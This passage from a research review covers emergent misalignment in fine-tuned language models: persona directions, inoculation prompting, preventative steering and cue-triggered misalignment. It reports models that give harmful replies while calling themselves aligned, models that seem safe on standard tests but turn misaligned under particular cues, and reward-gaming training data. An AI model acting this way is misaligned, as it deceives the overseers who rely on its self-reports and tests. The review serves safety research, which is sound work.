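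Schreiber and Goldstein add that broad misalignment appears late. In the runs that became misaligned, the model had on average learned 93% of the coding task before they could detect it. They conclude that stopping early prevents it, but they counted a stopping point as safe if they found no statistically significant difference, which could miss a small change. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the measured misalignment was still zero. The character may therefore begin to strengthen before it affects many replies.

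### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model acquires a general evil persona. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between the original model's activations and its average activation on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to produce more harmful replies. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

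They then tested whether a villain created by prompting shows the same pattern. They instructed one version of each model to be evil and showed another version eight examples of evil replies. The table gives the correlation between distance and harm on a more general set of prompts.

| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Told to be evil | Given evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
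| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

Only fine-tuning gives a strong negative correlation in all four models. Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the persona explanation, but in Olmo the instruction to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning. The results are also consistent with a persona that fine-tuning strengthens most in situations like those in the training data, though they rule out a simple switch that makes a model equally evil everywhere.

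A second result is harder to reconcile with a single shared misaligned persona. Li and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned Olmo model. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised it to 15.3%. A safety team that assumed one misalignment direction applied to every model could therefore make a model more misaligned.

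### Behaviour and self-description

If the fine-tuned model has adopted a consistent bad character, its description of itself should match its behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. They asked each fine-tuned model 350 questions that could draw out harmful replies. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

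The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time, which fits their behaviour. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice picked the aligned description every time. Yet the models trained on bad security advice and bad legal advice were among the most harmful. When given each question ten times, they gave at least one harmful reply to 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

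In another test, each model was given one of its own replies and an invented alternative, and had to pick the one it would be more likely to write. Weckauff and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, and the table gives that model's results on both tests.

| Training data | Picked the misaligned description | Picked its own reply when harmful | Picked its own reply when harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
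| Financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Sports advice | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |

The division is the same as in Qwen, though less sharp. The harmless column is unreliable for the first three models because each had only six to eight harmless replies to test.

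The second test is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Each choice was between a harmful reply and a harmless one, so a model that always picked the harmless reply would reject all its own harmful replies and accept all its own harmless ones. The insecure-code version of Qwen came close to this, picking its own harmful replies 14% of the time and its own harmless ones 97% of the time. A model with these results may be unable to recognise its own writing. Much like the first test, this one shows which character the model describes as its own.

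Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent-persona" models and the second "inverted-persona" models. But a model in the second group could also be expressing a coherent deceptive character, since a competent saboteur would claim to be trustworthy. Their preliminary analysis of activations gives some evidence against this. In every model, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for self-assessment, which suggests that the two can change independently. On both interpretations, a model can behave harmfully while claiming to be aligned, so asking it whether it is misaligned is a poor safety test.

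The models were also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Every model had a higher rate of harm when the researchers counted the worst of ten replies than when they counted a single reply. A model that gives a harmful reply to a question 20% of the time will give at least one harmful reply in ten attempts 89% of the time. A figure above 90% on the ten-attempt measure therefore doesn't mean that the model behaves like a villain in most conversations.

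### Comparison with role-played villains

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning may also damage a model's general ability to play characters. They trained two versions of each of four large models, one on insecure code and one on secure code. Each version played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. For each character, it answered 30 questions about morality ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

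Fine-tuning on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measure this by robustness, which is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated answers. Robustness fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so the spread of answers was about 4 times and 2.5 times as large as before. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning on code in general, but in GPT-4o the larger swings appeared almost only after insecure code. Answers to the same question in the same role differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, two after secure code and none before fine-tuning.

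None of the models lost a statistically detectable amount of accuracy on a test of general knowledge. GPT-4o also made no mistakes on a simple task that required it to look up a number and return it in the same format as the questionnaire, so it could still follow the questionnaire's instructions. Both tests need only a letter or a digit, so they could miss other kinds of damage. In open-ended replies, Qwen3's coherence fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after insecure code, but it fell even further, to 45.6, after secure code.

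They also examined the activations of one model, Qwen3-235B, while it prepared to play 1,000 characters. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of these activations along direction $i$, the effective number of directions is

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The measure is 10 when variance is equal in ten directions and 1 when it is all in one direction. In the final layer, it was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than before, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the change from secure code, so the characters had become somewhat less distinct. But averaged over all layers, the extra drop was only about half a percentage point, and the comparison uses one training run for each kind of code.

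Costa and Vicente tested whether the misaligned model resembles an ordinary villain by asking the original versions of three models to play eight toxic characters, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a cult lieutenant. These characters rated care and fairness low. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, still rated care and fairness highly and raised their ratings for other values, such as authority and purity, a pattern that none of the eight characters reproduced.

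This is evidence against those eight characters, but a model that hides its bad character might also rate care and fairness highly. In experiments by Weckauff and colleagues, training on insecure code led models to describe themselves as aligned. A fairer comparison would use models trained on bad financial advice, which describe themselves as misaligned. Still, deception doesn't obviously explain why the models rated nearly all the values highly. That looks more like a loss of distinctions between values, as Costa and Vicente suggest.

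### Reversing the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt computed a persona direction by contrasting a model's misaligned replies with its aligned ones. Adding this direction to a different model that shared only pretraining with the first raised misalignment to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. Removing the direction from a model trained on bad medical advice lowered its misalignment from 21% to 10%. The direction therefore helps cause misalignment, but adding it does not reliably produce a misaligned persona, and removing it does not eliminate the misalignment.

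Reversing the direction during training increased misalignment instead of reducing it. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations away from the misaligned persona while the model learned from bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24% to 50%, whereas it was between 16% and 19% when they pushed along random directions. The result held in all three training runs.

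Their explanation is that training compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the bad advice requires an activation of 5 along the persona direction, and steering subtracts 4. The parameters must then learn to produce 9, so the activation rises to 9 when the steering stops. Chen and colleagues, who developed persona vectors, applied the same reasoning in reverse by adding the unwanted persona during training so that the parameters would learn less of it.

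In another experiment, suppressing the persona during training did work. Drake and Eberstadt trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code while removing all activation along the persona direction, then tested it without this intervention. Among coherent prose replies, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. They attribute the different outcomes of the two experiments to the data, arguing that the persona is a convenient shortcut for writing insecure code but part of the solution for giving bad medical advice. However, the experiments also differed in model size, training method and intervention. Training can adjust a model's parameters to offset a fixed push, but it can't restore a component at a layer where the intervention deletes it entirely.

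The training method itself made a large difference. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose rank limits how complex the change can be. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters. The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code, including the cosine between the change in its activations and the persona direction.

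| Method | Misaligned replies | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a method with little capacity reuses the existing bad persona, while full fine-tuning can learn the narrow habit separately. This is a limited exception to the tendency Soligo and colleagues describe. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still made the same model misaligned in about 22% of its replies, and GPT-4o becomes misaligned after full fine-tuning even on insecure code.

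The cosine in the last row is negative, but full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations away from the persona by nearly the same amount, and the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. The negative cosine therefore doesn't indicate an especially virtuous model. As with other reversed vectors, the activations moved away from one persona without the model adopting the opposite one.

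### One character, several, or a damaged model

The evidence fits a mixture of related bad characters better than one stable opposite of the assistant. The toxic-persona feature is a good candidate for a component these characters share, since it was active in all the misaligned versions of GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues examined. But the models' behaviour varied with their training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations.

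*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a larger comparison. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar pattern inside Qwen. After they corrected for directions along which all activations tend to vary, persona directions from different data sets had cosines of 0.03 to 0.27 with each other, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for directions from repeated runs on the same insecure code.

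The best evidence for a stable character comes from the models trained on bad financial advice, which behave badly on many subjects and describe themselves in ways that match. Even these models don't behave badly in every reply. Weckauff and colleagues also point out that the models may be saying what a villain would say about itself, without any knowledge of their own behaviour.

Training damages some models, but damage can't be the main cause of misalignment. Wang and colleagues cite another group's work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned replies 40% of the time while 99% of its replies were coherent. Damage alone also wouldn't explain why strengthening one feature causes misalignment and weakening it removes most of the misalignment. The evidence for damage is strongest in Costa and Vicente's Qwen models, but harmless training on secure code also caused much of the damage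 there.

None of these studies measured whether a model keeps the same bad character throughout a long conversation. If a model keeps one character within each conversation but shows different ones across conversations, it has several coherent personas. If the character also changes from one reply to the next, the word "persona" overstates its coherence. Maiya and colleagues deliberately trained a saboteur using a detailed constitution. In emergent misalignment, models become villainous without one, and so far the resulting character is recognisable but uneven.

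## How contrasting data ties an unwanted persona to a cue

Fine-tuning can attach a bad persona to a feature of the prompt, so the model behaves well in ordinary tests but badly when that feature appears. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. Any feature that the bad training examples share and the good ones lack can become the cue, including the subject, the layout or an instruction. Some developers create cues on purpose, because a persona that depends on one is easier to keep out of everyday use.

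### Asking for the behaviour during training

Suppose a developer has thousands of useful conversations in which the assistant also flatters the user. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for flattery to each conversation, trains the model on the unchanged replies, and leaves the instruction out after training. The aim is for the model to learn to flatter only when asked.

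Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed this with two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and capital letters. With no added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

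They explain that less surprising text changes a model less during training. As a made-up example, suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The loss, $-\ln p$, is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so with the instruction the model has little left to learn about Spanish. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model learns to write in capital letters.

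The same method worked on emergent misalignment. A one-sentence description of the assistant as malicious greatly reduced broad misalignment from three data sets, one of which contained only eccentric opinions about art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. A similar sentence that mentioned no fault gave no protection, so the meaning of the instruction matters. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob." worked about as well as the direct instruction.

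A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) found that instructions which brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually gave better protection. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. This supports the idea that a persona the model can already produce on request is easier to keep out of its default behaviour. The fifth case fits less well, because the instructions reduced the cheating that Qwen 2 learned on programming tests even though none of them had made it cheat before training. An instruction can make cheating more probable without producing any in a small sample, but the explanation based on surprise may also be incomplete.

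Wichers and colleagues also checked whether inoculation made the behaviour easier to request later. It did in two of six models, and one of them, Qwen 2.5, also became more willing to follow other harmful instructions. By contrast, a model trained on hostile Reddit replies was less hostile after inoculation, even when prompted to be hostile.

### Adding the trait's direction during training

Preventative steering does something similar with activations instead of words. Chen and colleagues add the unwanted persona vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Lambert's explanation is that the model then doesn't need to shift along that direction itself.

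The developers of preventative steering recommended it partly because it preserves general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested what else it changes. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic answers or on invented facts, which raised the trait score to between 89% and 100%. They then repeated the training with increasing amounts of steering. The table shows how much of the trait remained at the strongest setting. The last column gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench after training on invented facts, first without steering and then at the strongest setting.

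| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

Steering hardly changed coherence or general knowledge, but it did not eliminate hallucination or sycophancy. Steering against hallucination changed the models' response to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. Much of this change may have reversed an effect of the earlier training, since training on invented facts had made the models much more compliant with harmful requests. The side effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and less consistent. In the 14-billion-parameter model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test, while the score for harmful answers on another fell from 67% to 61%.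 Each result comes from a single training run.

Users can't type a steering vector into a chat, which may be an advantage over an inoculation prompt. However, Tang and colleagues didn't search for prompts that bring the trait back, so their audit covers the models' default behaviour and gives little evidence about how easily someone could elicit the trait.

### Good data can hide a bad persona

Developers often dilute bad data with good data, or train on good data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested both methods by asking the models the usual questions for detecting emergent misalignment, with and without cues from the bad data.

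In the simplest case, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of ordinary recipes and fish recipes that contained something harmful. It then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the questions mentioned the sea or fishing, some of its answers were misaligned, including answers unrelated to food. In the other cases, the bad data was insecure code, and the cue was either a request to format the answer like code or wording about teaching materials.

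| Training data | Model | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% harmful fish recipes, 80% ordinary recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
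| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

Without the cue, both models stayed below the limits in the third column even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code. A developer who tested with only the standard questions would conclude that the good data had solved the problem.

The good data weakened the bad persona as well as hiding it. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gives misaligned answers about 20% of the time without cues and 65% with coding cues, so 22.3% is an improvement. Training on helpful chats after the insecure code left much less misalignment than mixing the two. Perhaps the later training partly overwrites what the model learned about code, whereas training on a mixture keeps reinforcing the difference between the two kinds of data. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

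The researchers propose that fine-tuning lowers the loss in two ways, by changing the model's general tendencies and by teaching it tendencies that depend on context. Good data without the cue works against the general change but does little to remove the tendency tied to the cue.

### Cues with the opposite meaning

An inoculation prompt is a cue by design, so restoring it can unsurprisingly bring the behaviour back. More worryingly, harmless and even opposite instructions can do the same. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code could still make it broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from similar models by instructing them in the system prompt to be honest or seek the truth. The same prompts did not do this to the original model or to one trained on secure code.

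In the clearest example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 individually harmless answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner's music, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the answer format that the 90 examples shared, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. Seven of the ten said Hitler at most 1% of the time without the prompt, but the successfully inoculated models said it almost every time when the prompt was present. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

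Inoculation therefore made this persona rarer by default and easier to elicit with the right words. The effect on general questions was smaller. Inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time without the inoculation prompt and 13% with it, compared with 11% for models that had no inoculation. The cues that worked were also unpredictable. An instruction to be funny when role-playing brought out the persona in up to 90% of answers from some models and in none from others. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only instructions very similar to it brought out the persona.

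An instruction has many features besides its meaning, including its position, grammar and particular words. If every bad example contains the same instruction, all these features predict the bad behaviour equally well, so the model can't learn from the data that only the meaning matters. An instruction to *never adopt* a persona shares most of the other features with an instruction to *adopt* it, so it can trigger the persona too. This resembles ironic rebound, in which forbidding a word makes it more likely, but here the effect comes from fine-tuning and involves a whole persona.

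Other experiments fit this account. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculated traits leaked into answers to prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the same kind of task. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the plain request with an invented token. After the model was fine-tuned on risky advice, ordinary phrases that resembled the training prompt still raised misalignment, though none contained the token. The same phrases had no such effect before the fine-tuning.

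Similar wording is only a rough guide to which prompts will bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the model's activations just before it replied were a better predictor than the text. Prompts whose activations were closer to those for the inoculation prompt tended to bring the behaviour back more strongly. A developer could use this similarity to choose which prompts to test, but it can only rank prompts that someone has already thought of.

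### When clean examples strengthen the effect

In the recipe and code experiments, the good data limited a persona that the bad data could produce alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a trait hardly appeared until they added good data. They call the examples associated with the trait "poisoned" and the others "clean", although most of the traits they studied are harmless.

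Models can pick up a trait from unrelated text written by a copy of themselves that has it, an effect known as subliminal learning. In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of Qwen trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that Qwen had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name, the trained copy answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

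Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as on the mixture still produced no German answers, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4.0% German answers. When the researchers removed the names from every example, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

In a second experiment, which didn't involve subliminal learning, the researchers trained Qwen on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and the assistant gave an obsolete name from an 1838 book. In later conversations with Michael on other subjects, 8.1% of the replies showed a 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users got names still in use raised this to 71.9%. The persona was less coherent than this figure suggests. When a human rater checked a second model's replies that the judge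 model had accepted, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. Many of the others contained old-fashioned fragments without a consistent character.

The effect was weaker for misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on answers that gamed the stated scoring rule of a harmless task, under an inoculation prompt that made passing the grader the only goal. With 970 such examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt. With only 194 of them and 776 clean answers under an ordinary prompt, the rate more than doubled to 15.7%. The model trained on this mix gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time under the ordinary prompt, about the same as the untrained model. These figures come from the worst point in each training run, which raises them slightly.

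The clean examples worked best when they closely resembled the poisoned ones. In the next table, the data is 100% poisoned in the last row and 20% poisoned in all the others.

| Clean data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| General instructions | 9.7% |
| Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
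| School mathematics problems | 6.0% |
| None | 6.7% |

The harmless traits depended even more on similarity. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers. In other runs, replacing half the lists lowered the rate from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers to the instructions. In the bird experiment, modern names for the same birds gave a rate of 60.1%, names of other birds gave about 40%, and general instructions had almost no effect. The most effective clean data therefore resembled the other half of a contrastive pair, with the same task and format but without the name or the trait.

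### Why the clean examples matter

Someone who always has oysters with wine and then feels ill can't tell which one caused the illness. A few evenings of wine alone, without illness, would suggest it was the oysters. In the German experiment, the task of continuing a number list corresponds to the wine, and the name Michael corresponds to the oysters.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large coefficients. Let the trait have size 1 in every poisoned example, and let $t$ and $g$ be the parts of it that the model attributes to the task and to the name. Ignoring noise, the model chooses $t$ and $g$ to minimise

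$$n_p(1-t-g)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,t^2+c\,g^2$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the tendency to stay close to the original model. They act like extra examples without the trait, which contain only the task (for $a$) or only the name (for $c$). Because the task is a much more prominent part of the prompt than a single name, a small change in the parameters is enough to link the trait to the task, so $a$ is much smaller than $c$.

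At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, so

$$n_p(1-t-g)=(a+q\,n_c)\,t=c\,g$$

Solving for $g$, which Clarke and colleagues call $L$, gives

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

With $a=50$, $c=1{,}500$, $n_p=5{,}000$, $q=1$ and no clean examples, the two fractions are 0.3 and 30, so $L=1/31.3\approx0.03$. The model attributes 30 times as much of the trait to the task as to the name. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve a number list, so the trait hardly appears. Adding 100,000 clean examples lowers the second fraction to about 0.015 and raises $L$ to about 0.76. The task now often occurs without the trait, so the name is the better explanation.

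If the clean data are unrelated, $q=0$ and $L$ stays at 0.03 however many clean examples there are. At $q=0.01$, 100,000 clean examples raise $L$ to 0.37. The number of poisoned examples also affects $L$, which is 0.25 with only 500 poisoned examples and 100,000 perfectly matched clean ones.

Activation measurements in the German-speaking models support this account. Clarke and colleagues found that training on poisoned lists alone shifted activations slightly toward the direction for German whatever name the prompt contained, although the model still answered in English. After training on the mixture, the shift was six times as large for prompts containing "Michael" and almost zero for other names.

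The formula reproduces the general shape of the results but doesn't predict exact percentages, since Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration. It also fails in some cases. It implies that poisoned data alone never has much effect, but a small Gemma model began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 or more poisoned lists and no clean ones. And with only 500 poisoned lists, adding too many clean ones lowered the rate again.

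Clean data also doesn't strengthen every bad persona. Training Qwen3-8B on bad financial advice, without any clean data, made 54.0% of its answers misaligned. Adding an inoculation prompt during training lowered this to 11.3%, and restoring the prompt after training raised it to 53.4%. In this experiment, inoculation tied the persona to a cue and left it about as strong as before.

### Ways to weaken the cue

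If surprise drives the unwanted learning, a model should learn less from text it could have written itself. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt both to generate the answers and to train on them. After GPT-4.1 was trained on another model's wrong answers, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned under that prompt. The rate was 11.6% after training on its own wrong answers, known as on-policy data, and prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning had no effect. In a version with a longer prompt, on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

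Reasoning written before each answer may also help, because it can give an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, such as that the user asked for one. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included such reasoning. It still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers written after it, so most of the improvement doesn't require the model to learn from the reasoning.

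These results may help explain why inoculation has worked well at Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the company found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and reasoning. Anthropic tested the models without the inoculation prompt, so the figure describes their default behaviour.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) change which examples receive the inoculation prompt. In their method, stratified inoculation prompting, a developer picks a few examples that clearly lack the unwanted trait and trains on them under varied ordinary prompts, some of which explicitly negate the inoculation prompt. All other examples keep the inoculation prompt. This gives the model direct evidence that a prompt doesn't call for the trait just because it shares keywords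 with the inoculation prompt or has a similar form.

Across six combinations of model and trait, the clean examples made up 5% of the data, and repetition raised their share of training to 25%. In all six, the unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation, even with kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. Emergent misalignment was also lower in all three experiments with harmful advice. When examples were sorted wrongly, bad answers under ordinary prompts brought much of the trait back, while clean answers under the inoculation prompt did little harm.

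Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately introduced this second kind of mistake to weaken the inoculation prompt as a cue. In this method, which they call backdoor dilution, they replaced up to half of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones. The trait became less frequent under the prompt roughly in proportion, so replacing half of the bad answers about halved it. Under ordinary prompts it stayed rare on average. An inoculation prompt can therefore protect a model's default behaviour without perfectly predicting the trait, but dilution at these levels didn't remove the trait. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies a similar idea after inoculation, by restoring the prompt and training the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

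Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tried making the cue harder to find. They trained models to show the trait only when the inoculation prompt came with a particular password, using examples that paired wrong passwords with clean answers. Even the most effective wrong password brought out much less of the trait than the right one. A company that runs its own model could delete the password from users' messages, but this wouldn't protect a model that people can download and run themselves.
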